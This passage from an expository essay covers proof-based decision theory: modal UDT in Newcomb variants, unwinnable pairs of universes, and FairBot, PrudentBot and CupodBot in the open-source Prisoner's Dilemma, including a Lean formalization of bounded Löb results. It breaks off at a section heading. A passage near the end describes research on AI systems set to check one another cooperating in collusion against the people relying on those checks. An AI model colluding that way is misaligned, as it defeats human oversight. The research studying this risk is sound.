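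1. F(B, B) is the same as P(B), so B ↔ T(P(B)). This is the equation for T's action in P, so T's action is B.
2. T's action therefore matches the prediction, and T gets the second-best outcome.
3. An agent that always takes some other action, without reasoning, gets the best outcome.
4. The variable a occurs only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional.

When modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes plays against a prediction of itself, the good outcome is ¬(b ↔ b), which is ⊥. With ⊥ for u, Slepnev's formula from the previous section simplifies to b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b. At world 0, b is true because every box is true. At world 1, b is false because □¬b is false and □b is true. From world 2 onwards, □b is false, so b is true. The agent therefore takes the first action and gets the bad outcome, whereas an agent that always takes the second action gets the good one.

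PA can't prove that modal UDT takes the first action, because this is false in world 1. An agent with the added axiom ¬□□⊥ can prove it and therefore takes the second action and wins, as the optimality theorem requires. But this agent is a new decision theory with its own evil problem, in which the prediction doesn't settle until world 4. An agent with the axiom ¬□⁴⊥ wins on that problem but loses on another, and so on.

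Christiano argued that the rival wins by thinking longer, not by being wiser. To beat a UDT agent in problems like these, the rival has to work out what the UDT agent does and then respond, which takes longer than the UDT agent's own reasoning. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the rival decides.

An agent that always takes the second action wins modal UDT's evil problem without any reasoning, but choosing it for a good reason over an agent that always takes the first action requires knowing what modal UDT does. Christiano himself noticed a harder case, in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent that has also been told that the causal agent takes both boxes. The real agent has been told the same thing, so it is again a copy of the simulated one, and the information doesn't help it. It would have to know that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. No one can truthfully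 tell it this, because an agent that knew it would take both boxes, the simulated agent would do the same, and the opaque box would be empty.

The agent also has little reason to regret its choice in an evil problem. A rival does better, but Fallenstein points out that if *this* agent had acted differently, the prediction would have been different too, and the agent would still have got the second-best outcome. In the formal version, F₁(B, B) is ⊥ for every B.

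### A predictor that needs a proof

In the version of Newcomb's problem that modal UDT solves, the predictor runs the agent. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA *proves* that the agent takes one box. If a means that the agent takes one box, the box is full exactly when □a is true. An agent that takes one box without reasoning gets $1,000,000, because its action is ⊤, which PA proves. No agent can do better, since PA is sound and never proves that a two-boxer takes one box.

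Modal UDT does much worse. As before, it looks for proofs about the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, in that order. Suppose it tries one-boxing first for each payoff:

| World | First test that succeeds | Action | Is the box full? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing → $1,001,000 | one box | yes | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | yes | $1,001,000 |
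| 2 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | no | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing → $1,000,000 | one box | no | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | no | $0 or $1,000 |

Worlds 0 and 1 begin as they did when the predictor ran the agent. But at world 1, the agent takes two boxes and the box is still full, because □a depends only on world 0, where the agent took one box. So at world 2, the implication from two-boxing to $1,001,000 is non-vacuously true, with world 1 as an instance, and the agent takes two boxes again. The box is now empty, because the agent took two boxes at world 1.

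At world 3, both tests for $1,001,000 fail. World 0 is the only lower world where the agent takes one box, so one-boxing still seems to imply $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes one box and gets nothing. By world 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so neither action implies any single payoff. Every test fails at world 4 and all higher worlds, so the agent takes its default action. It gets $1,000 if the default is to take two boxes and $0 if the default is to take one.

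The result is different if the agent tries two-boxing first:

| World | First test that succeeds | Action | Is the box full? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | yes | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing → $1,001,000 | two boxes | no | $1,000 |
| 2 | one-boxing → $1,001,000 | one box | no | $0 |
| 3 and above | one-boxing → $0 | one box | no | $0 |

This agent takes one box and gets nothing, whatever its default action is. PA proves that one-boxing yields exactly $0 but can't prove any exact payoff for two-boxing, which yields $1,001,000 at world 0 and $1,000 at world 1. The agent therefore takes the only action whose payoff it can predict, even though that payoff is the worst on the list. If it tested for "at least" each payoff instead, it would take two boxes and get $1,000 with either order, because PA proves that two-boxing yields at least $1,000.

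Fallenstein and Soares tried this problem in their Haskell program and reported that, if the code was correct, modal UDT does whatever its default action is. They had previously reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and found the error in that proof only after the program's output contradicted it. The first table matches their report, but the second shows that the result doesn't hold for every search order.

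The agent loses the $1,000,000 because it tests for $1,001,000, a prize it can't get. If it left out those tests and tried one-boxing first, its first test would be whether one-boxing implies $1,000,000. This would succeed at world 0, where the box is full, then at world 1, and so on at every world. PA would therefore prove that the agent takes one box, and the predictor would fill the box. In the original problem, the impossible top prize only prevented PA from proving what the agent does, whereas here the agent needs PA to prove that it one-boxes to get the $1,000,000.

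Adding consistency axioms doesn't win the $1,000,000 either. With the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥, an agent that tries one-boxing first ignores the first k worlds and then goes through the same sequence k worlds later. An agent that tries two-boxing first now takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. It takes two boxes at world 0, so the opaque box is empty at every later world, and even the axiom ¬□⊥ lets it prove that two-boxing yields $1,000. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because a problem whose predictor relies on proofs about the agent isn't extensional.

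### Two universes that no theory can win

No modal decision theory is better than modal UDT for such problems. LaVictoire, with help from Herreshoff, found a pair of problems that shows this. Both problems have two actions, a and not-a, and two outcomes, good and bad.

- In universe 1, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does a.
- In universe 2, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does not-a.

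Each universe is easy to win on its own. An agent that always does a wins in universe 1, and an agent that always does not-a wins in universe 2. Both of these are modal decision theories. But **no modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both universes.**

To prove this, take any modal decision theory T. Let A₁ mean that T does a in universe 1, and let A₂ mean that T does a in universe 2. We first show that PA proves

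□⊥ → (A₁ ↔ A₂).

If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so every boxed formula is true. T's formulas are fully modalized, so their values are then fixed, whichever universe T is in.

Now suppose that T wins in both universes:

1. PA proves A₁, because T wins in universe 1.
2. PA proves ¬A₂, because T wins in universe 2.
3. PA therefore proves that A₁ and A₂ have different truth values.
4. By the formula above, PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
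5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.

PA is consistent, so T loses in at least one universe.

In terms of worlds, T would have to do a at every world in universe 1 and not-a at every world in universe 2. It can't, because at world 0 it has no information about which universe it is in. Modal UDT wins in one universe and loses in the other, and which one it wins in depends on the order of its search. If it tries a first, it does a at every world in universe 1, but in universe 2 it does a at worlds 0 and 1 and not-a from world 2 onwards. So its actual action in universe 2 is not-a, but PA can't prove this, and the outcome is bad.

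This is a much more serious failure than an evil problem. No extra axiom can help, because the proof covers every modal theory, including those that search for proofs in stronger systems. The failure also doesn't depend on how long the rival thinks, since the winner in each universe is an agent that doesn't think at all. The predictor applies the same condition to every theory, and the condition may even seem reasonable. The agent must take a certain action, and it must be provable that it will.

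### Stronger predictors and stronger agents

Perhaps a predictor that uses PA is too weak. Let PA+n be PA with the consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which rules out the first n worlds. A predictor that uses PA+100 can ignore what the agent does at the first hundred worlds, where many of the oddities above occur.

In Newcomb's problem, strengthening the predictor only delays the failure. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if PA+100 proves one-boxing, and modal UDT searches in PA and tries one-boxing first. Then the box is full at every world up to 100, since there are no lower worlds for the predictor to consider. The agent takes one box at world 0, then takes both boxes at worlds 1 to 100 and gets $1,001,000 at each. At world 101 it takes both boxes and finds the opaque box empty. At world 102 it takes one box and gets nothing, and from world 103 onwards it takes its default action. The agent's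 choice depends on what the predictor can prove, so strengthening the predictor also moves the point at which that choice stops changing.

A commenter wondered whether LaVictoire's result for the pair of universes still holds if both use PA+100. LaVictoire's proof no longer works in that case, because its last steps only show that PA+100 proves the consistency of PA, which it does anyway. The commenter then decided that the new pair is trivial to win with an agent that does one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

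This is right if the two universes differ in some other way that the agent can look for. Suppose the room is red in universe 1 and blue in universe 2, and PA can prove this. The agent does a if and only if PA proves that the room is red. In universe 1, PA proves that the agent does a. In universe 2, PA can refute the claim that the room is red, so it could prove that claim only if PA were inconsistent, and the agent's doing a is equivalent to □⊥. PA can't prove that □⊥ is false, but PA+1 and PA+100 can, so the agent wins in both universes.

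Without such a difference, the new pair is also unwinnable. At every world up to 100, the predictor has no worlds to consider, so the outcome is good in both universes. The agent's action at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds, so by induction it does the same thing in both universes at every world up to 100. But to win in both, it would have to do a in one and not-a in the other at world 100. We can also repeat LaVictoire's proof with □¹⁰¹⊥ in place of □⊥. PA+100 would then have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem again rules out.

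In modal UDT, later tests can't rely on the failure of earlier ones, because when a test finds no proof, PA can't prove that it found none. *Escalating modal UDT* therefore uses a stronger system for each new test: PA+1 for the first, PA+2 for the second, and so on. Each system proves the consistency of the ones before it, so the agent can often prove at a later stage that its earlier searches failed.

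LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with enough consistency axioms could always predict this agent, as long as the payoff is a simple function of what the agent does and what the predictor proves. He also conjectured that the agent would then do well. Both conjectures are false, as two small universes show. The agent can do a or b, and doing b always pays 5. In the first universe, doing a pays 10 if the predictor proves that the agent will do b, and 0 otherwise:

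```
def U():
    if A() == a:
        return 10 if PA+100 proves "A() = b" else 0
    return 5
```

A sound predictor never proves that an agent will do b when it will do a, so a really pays 0 and b is the right choice. The agent does choose b, but PA+100 can't prove it. If the agent tries a first, it goes through these stages:

| World | Does PA+100 "prove" b? | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
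| 0 to 100 | yes | a | 10 |
| 101 | no | a | 0 |
| 102 and above | no | b | 5 |

PA+100 can't rule out world 100, in which the agent does a. In that world, all the axioms of PA+100 are true, but PA+100 proves a contradiction and therefore also "proves" that the agent will do b, which is why the agent does a. Replacing 100 with a larger number moves the switch from a to b up by the same amount, so no such predictor can rule out every world in which the agent does a.

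The second universe swaps the 10 and the 0. Doing a yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent will do b, and 10 otherwise. An agent that always does a gets 10, but escalating modal UDT gets only 5. At world 1, it does a and gets 0, since the predictor "proves" everything there, and this one instance prevents the agent from ever proving that a yields 10. From world 4 onwards, it does b, because it can prove that b yields 5. It therefore gets less than the constant agent even though PA+100 correctly predicts its action.

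One suggested way to predict modal UDT reliably is to give the predictor all the true sentences of some level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks sentences of arithmetic by how many times they alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Such a predictor is far less realistic than one that searches for proofs in PA+100. No program can list even the true sentences of the form "no number has this checkable property", since we could use such a list to determine which programs never halt.

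### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Every agent so far has had unlimited power to search for proofs. This power is a disadvantage in *agent simulates predictor*, a problem due to the computer scientist Gary Drescher. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent but can still reason about the agent in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. Once it knows this, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves the box empty.

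Slepnev gave a formal version in 2011. LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares a similar version with one that turns out well. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In each version, either the agent or the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the other searches only proofs in ZFC up to a large length N. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box only if it first finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent checks the four payoffs in descending order, starting at $1,001,000, and takes two boxes if it finds no proof.

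Both versions rely on the same lemma. Suppose a program returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it halts within some fixed number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns 1, PA can prove this by checking the finite record of the run. A proof is "short" if its length grows roughly with the number of digits in N, so it is well within the limit for large enough N.

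In the successful version, the *agent* has the limited search in ZFC:

1. The agent's search is finite, so by the lemma ZFC quickly proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing leads to a full box and $1,000,000.
3. ZFC doesn't prove that either action leads to $1,001,000. If it did, the agent would take that action and not get the money, and ZFC could check this and derive a contradiction. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000.
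4. So the agent takes one box. Since this took a finite number of steps, PA proves it, and the predictor fills the box.

The predictor in this version is much like the one that defeated modal UDT, since both use PA with no limit on proof length, but the agents differ. Modal UDT acts on whether a proof exists at all, and PA can't always prove that none does. An agent with a limited proof search is an ordinary program, so PA can verify its choice by tracing the program's steps.

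Now swap the two searches, so that the *predictor* has the limited search in ZFC and the agent has the unlimited one in PA. The predictor is now an ordinary program that the agent can simulate, and there are two possibilities:

- If the predictor fills the box, PA can prove this by checking the run. So PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes two boxes.
- If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA can prove this too. PA then proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. It proves nothing better about either action, so the agent takes two boxes.

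This argument has a short proof in ZFC. The predictor finds the proof that the agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been less powerful, or had not used its power, it could have gotten $1,000,000.

One comment on LaVictoire's post partly defends the agent. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no grounds for trusting the predictor and perhaps ought to take both boxes. But the comment also calls it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. One might expect an agent that knew nothing about the predictor's reliability to prove neither. Instead, this agent treats the empty box as a fixed fact, although the box is empty only because of how the agent chooses.

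The defence is weaker against someone who is bargaining than against a predictor of unknown quality. Slepnev described a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, and a human who knows this can write 9. The agent works out that the human wrote 9, proves that writing 1 yields 1 and anything higher yields nothing, and writes 1. A less capable agent might have got an even split.

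### Are these problems fair?

These results could easily be dismissed if the problems were unfair. The usual test of fairness is whether the payoff depends only on what the agent does. For updateless theories, Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories* widens this to include problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any possible sensory input. Counterfactual mugging is fair by this standard, since the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. But evil problems are fair too, and every theory loses one of them. Some of drnickbone's readers concluded that evil problems must be unfair in a new way, because the set-up is built from one particular theory, which handicaps anyone who uses it.

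That can't be the whole explanation, because a TDT agent can do worse than a causal agent even when the predictor singles out neither theory. In a version another reader proposed, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal agent or a TDT agent. The opaque box is full only when the simulated agent uses TDT, which happens half the time. A real causal agent takes both boxes and gets $501,000 on average, while a real TDT agent takes one and gets $500,000. The TDT agent can't improve on this by copying the causal agent, because the simulated TDT agent would do the same and both real agents would get $1,000.

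The decision problems with proof-based predictors aren't extensional, so they fail the usual test of fairness. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem*, Chris Leong raises a related doubt about Drescher's problem. He accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reaches it. In Drescher's problem, however, the predictor can predict only agents with simple enough algorithms, so the algorithm matters as well as the decision.

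One reply to Leong was that the problem looks fairer as a long series of predictions, where each predictor knows the results of all earlier rounds. A predictor that learns from experience would eventually recognise any consistent policy, whatever source code produced it, and then only the policy would matter. This seems right for agents that face the same problem many times, but it changes the problem, because the predictor in the one-shot version has to work from the agent's code.

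Another reply questioned whether it is useful to define a class of fair problems at all. On this view, a problem deserves attention if it captures part of a situation that agents will face, and Drescher's problem captures part of bargaining, just as Newcomb's captures part of cooperation. Proof-based predictors deserve attention for a similar reason, since anyone who wants to rely on a program might reasonably ask for a proof of what it will do. We should then look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that arise.

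LaVictoire's two universes limit what we can gain by combining theories that do well on different problems. The combined theory would work out which problem it is facing and use the better theory for it. To succeed in both universes, it would have to do a in universe 1 and not-a in universe 2, and PA would have to prove both. No modal decision theory can meet these requirements, even if the universes are painted different colours, because at world 0 it "proves" that its universe is every colour at once.

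## What happens when two such agents reason about each other?

The predictor that defeats modal UDT fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box, but it has no stake in the result. If we give it payoffs and let it and the agent read each other's source code, it becomes a second player. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before, two such players can cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other.

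### Cooperation without copies

J. V. Howard, Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it also defects against a program that does the same thing in another programming language. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is no better, because two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

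*FairBot* cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. If we write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", its definition is

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it cooperates only after finding a PA proof that the opponent does. It also cooperates with itself, though mutual defection may seem equally consistent because each player's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. Arbital's *Modal combat* treats the match as a fixed point. With p for FB(FB), the definition becomes p ↔ □p, which is Henkin's equation. Its only solution is ⊤, so both players cooperate.

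This argument relies on the players being the same program. Barasz and colleagues give another that doesn't. Take two FairBots with different source code, and let A mean that the first cooperates with the second and B that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each of the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
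3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Evaluating the equations A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A at the numbered worlds gives the same answer. Both A and B are true at world 0, where every sentence of the form □X is true, and neither can be false at a higher world unless the other is false at a lower one. Both are therefore true at every world, which makes them equivalent to ⊤.

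Nowhere does the derivation use "A if and only if B" as a premise. The two programs depend on each other because each responds to what PA can prove about the other. They needn't even search for proofs in the same theory. A FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom □⊥ cooperates with one that uses PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, although the two axioms contradict each other, because both theories contain PA and PA is enough for the argument. (The first of these FairBots is no longer unexploitable. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent would get its cooperation and defect.)

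### Asking how the opponent treats someone else

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. *PrudentBot* corrects this with a second test. It cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA + ¬□⊥ proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

| Row player's action first | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
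|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory for its second test because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search fails. FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, so proving that FairBot defects means proving that PA is consistent. PA can't do this, but PA + ¬□⊥ can. The same holds for PrudentBot itself, since PB(DB) is also equivalent to □⊥. Because PrudentBot passes the second test, the match between two PrudentBots reduces to p ↔ □p again, and they cooperate. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, its cooperation with itself would be equivalent to □⊥, so it would defect.

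Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, against the objection that doing so is a fault. They argue that many things play the same role as CooperateBot without being agents in any interesting sense. For example, a cold virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital. It doesn't, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

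PrudentBot isn't the best possible player, and "best" is hard to define. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it punishes the caution that makes PrudentBot safe. Slow variants of FairBot cooperate only if PA with many consistency axioms proves that the opponent cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slower variants.

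### Modal UDT as a player

Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* as one that decides whether to cooperate using a fully modalized formula about what its opponent does against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot's list is empty, and PrudentBot's contains DefectBot. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even when PA proves that they always behave alike.

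The equation for the simplest agent in Slepnev's account of logical causality reduces to A ↔ □O. If O means that the opponent cooperates, this is the definition of FairBot.

Modal UDT fits the definition too. Let a mean that it cooperates and b that its opponent does. From best to worst, its outcomes are ¬a ∧ b, a ∧ b, ¬a ∧ ¬b and a ∧ ¬b, and it tests in turn whether either action provably implies each of them. These tests mention modal UDT's own action, which the definition of a modal agent doesn't allow. But Barasz and colleagues prove that this makes no difference, because the fixed point theorem lets us solve for a and remove it from the right-hand side. So modal UDT is a modal agent with an empty list. We can now compute how it plays:

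- Against CooperateBot, it defects and gets 3, because PA proves that defecting implies 3.
- Against DefectBot, it defects and gets 1.
- Against an exact copy, it cooperates and gets 2. Swapping a and b leaves the pair of equations unchanged, and the solution is unique, so PA proves a ↔ b. The calculation is then the one for Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent.

Modal UDT does badly against FairBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when □a is true, which is also when the proof-based predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box. The four payoffs are also in the same order, so the tables from Newcomb's problem apply unchanged. If modal UDT tries cooperation first, it takes its default action. If it tries defection first, it cooperates while FairBot defects, and gets 0.

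Changing the search order or adding a true axiom would not let modal UDT achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while still getting 3 against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that **a modal agent with an empty list that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.** Once PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. An agent that checks only how its opponent treats it then gets the same results as against CooperateBot, so it must act the same way. Modal UDT defects against CooperateBot to get 3, so it can't have mutual cooperation with FairBot. If it left out its tests for the payoff of 3 and tried cooperation first, it would cooperate with both. PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot, which distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot. Modal UDT doesn't make this check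 because it considers only what follows from its own actions.

Modal UDT also fails against a near-copy. Suppose that two modal UDT agents differ only in which action they try first:

| World | Agent that tries cooperation first | Agent that tries defection first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 and above | default | default |

By world 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so every test fails, as it did with the proof-based predictor. If both agents default to defection, they get 1 each. Adding consistency axioms to both agents only delays this sequence. The 2011 agents, which used the chicken rule, had a similar problem with the order in which they checked their actions.

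In 2011, the designers of those agents considered such games trivial if the players had an oracle and were identical programs with identical payoffs. They thought games between different programs were moderately difficult, because their solutions without an oracle worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as Löbian cooperation does. They had no starting point for games between players with different payoffs.

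We can see the favouring by swapping the two actions in FairBot's code. This gives *CupodBot*, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When two CupodBots meet, Löb's theorem guarantees that they find such proofs, so both defect. The programs therefore reach whichever outcome their programmers told them to look for. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice is easy. But if there are two efficient outcomes and each player prefers a different one, each programmer has a reason to write a program that looks for their own favourite, and the proofs don't help them agree. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game without resolving it.

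### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above searches all possible proofs, so it needs an oracle. A program that is sure to finish must stop searching at some proof length k and defect if it has found nothing. One might expect two such programs to defect against each other, because the proof each is searching for seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, which would require another, and so on until the proof exceeded any length limit.

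In 2019, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that shows otherwise. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k symbols", and let X(k) be a statement about the number k. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restate the theorem, **if a suitable theory proves that □ₖX(k) → X(k) for every k above some number, then for all sufficiently large k, X(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.**

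Let X(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If X(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and a single proof in the theory establishes this for all k. So for all sufficiently large k, both copies find the proof of X(k) and cooperate. The regress does not arise, because the sentences refer to proofs by number instead of containing them. A single general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more to its length than the digits of k.

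Critch's proof made four assumptions about the theory. Duclaux and colleagues fix a specific theory, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and do without them as assumptions:

| Critch's assumption | In the specific theory |
|---|---|
| The theory can express every computable function | Holds, because the theory extends PA |
| The number k takes about log k symbols to write | Holds, because the theory writes numbers in binary |
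| The theory has a way to abbreviate long expressions | Not needed |
| If X has a proof of length n, the theory can prove this fact in a length proportional to n | Replaced by a weaker bound, a polynomial in n of degree 16, which they prove |

The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is far smaller than k when k is large enough. But the theorem doesn't give an explicit threshold for k. For very small k, the two copies defect, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding a threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak theory and tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

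### What the computer checked

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to formalize their theory, the bounded theorem and the matches between programs. Lean is a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the researchers designed the definitions and the statements. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions and the statements, not the proofs. More than half of the lines are for the polynomial bound in the last row of the table.

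They considered every pairing of twelve programs, including each program with itself, for 78 in all. They settled 69 for large enough k. One result answers a question that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022, about FairBot with limit k against CupodBot with the same limit:

1. Exchanging the two actions throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot, and the reverse.
2. The theory says that the two action symbols stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which. So exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
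3. If we exchange the actions in both programs, each search therefore succeeds or fails as before, and both players' actions are reversed.
4. But this exchange also turns the match into the same match with the players' seats swapped. So the players must take opposite actions.
5. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

When proof length is unlimited, the numbered worlds give the same result in two steps. FairBot's cooperation is equivalent to □⊥, and CupodBot's to ¬□⊥. This calculation doesn't settle the bounded case, because it depends on PA's inability to prove its own consistency. But a theory can prove that no proof of up to n symbols derives a contradiction, by checking every proof up to that length. The outcome of the bounded game depends on how long that consistency proof is.

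Nine pairings are unsettled, all because nobody knows whether a theory like this one can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction up to n symbols long. This affects PrudentBot most. The unlimited version uses a stronger theory to confirm that its opponent's search against DefectBot fails, but the bounded version can only use a larger limit. If PrudentBot uses the same k as its opponent for both tests, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the short consistency proofs exist, and defects against both if they don't.

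The formalization also corrected an error in the 2022 paper, which described a program that defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. The paper claimed that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone once k is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the implication, it defects, so it does not cooperate and the implication is vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent does. This is the five-and-ten problem in a two-player game. A companion program that *cooperates* if its cooperation provably implies its opponent's avoids this problem for the same reason a satisficer does. With unlimited proofs, the companion program is Slepnev's simple agent, and therefore FairBot.

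### How much the players can see

To test whether such programs would prosper among others, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations containing eight of their programs, including FairBot and CupodBot. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and assuming that the short consistency proofs don't exist, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. FairBot survived in every one. With the opposite assumption about consistency proofs, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. When the researchers added two programs that cooperate with everyone except one named opponent, one of which targets FairBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%.

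All of this assumes that the players can read each other's code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, keep that assumption but replace the proof search with a language model that reads the opponent's code and writes a response. Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over who its opponent might be. The program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. They measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the distribution removes.

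Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and with α = 1 they needed full transparency. The authors are concerned about AI systems whose developers set them to check one another, where mutual cooperation would mean collusion against the people relying on the checks. In that case, limiting what the systems can learn about each other would be a safeguard. But the single threshold depends on the unproved assumption about consistency proofs. If short consistency proofs exist, full cooperation also appears in some intervals of low transparency, with gaps in between, so a small reduction in transparency might restore collusion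 instead of preventing it.

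## How much computation do these definitions demand?

We used a four-row table to work out what modal UDT does in Newcomb's problem, but no computer can run the oracle program that the table describes. The table took little computation because we had already turned the problem into a short modal formula. An agent that starts from the source code of an arbitrary universe needs either an oracle, which no one can build, or a limit on the length of its proofs, which still leaves it with an astronomical amount of computation.

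### Why the agent needs an oracle

The definitions need the oracle to determine that a sentence has no proof. An ordinary program can discover that a sentence is provable by searching the proofs of PA, but if no proof exists, the program never halts. The top-down search can't lower its goal from $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 until it has established that no action provably yields $1,001,000. Similarly, the chicken rule requires the agent to establish that PA doesn't prove A() ≠ a for any action a before it compares utilities.

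An agent could try to avoid the oracle by running all the searches in parallel and acting on the first to succeed. In Newcomb's problem, this agent might first prove that two-boxing yields $1,000, then take both boxes and get $1,000.

No program can replace the oracle. Suppose a program could determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. We could then use it to check whether PA proves "P halts" for any program P. If P halts, PA proves this from the record of the run. If P runs forever, PA doesn't prove that it halts, because PA is sound. We would therefore have a general method for telling which programs halt, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

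The oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. The agent isn't an ordinary program, because it consults the oracle, and so the universe that contains the agent isn't one either. The definition is still not circular, because the agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs even when the sentence to be proved describes the agent.

This also explains why we can't prove in PA what the agent does by tracing its run, as we could for an ordinary program. In PA, we can confirm a positive answer from the oracle by checking the proof, but we can't confirm a negative answer, because that would require PA to prove its own consistency.

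Soares and Fallenstein offer their algorithm as a definition, not as something to run. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant explains that the group was trying only to define optimisation mathematically, not yet to make a good optimiser. The group's definition is relative to a formal system, in that the agent takes whichever action the system proves optimal, if there is one.

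That is a fair defence of a definition, but it doesn't show that a weaker agent would behave similarly. In one version of agent simulates predictor, the agent with the unlimited search got $1,000, but when the roles were swapped, the agent with the limited search got $1,000,000.

### What a length limit costs

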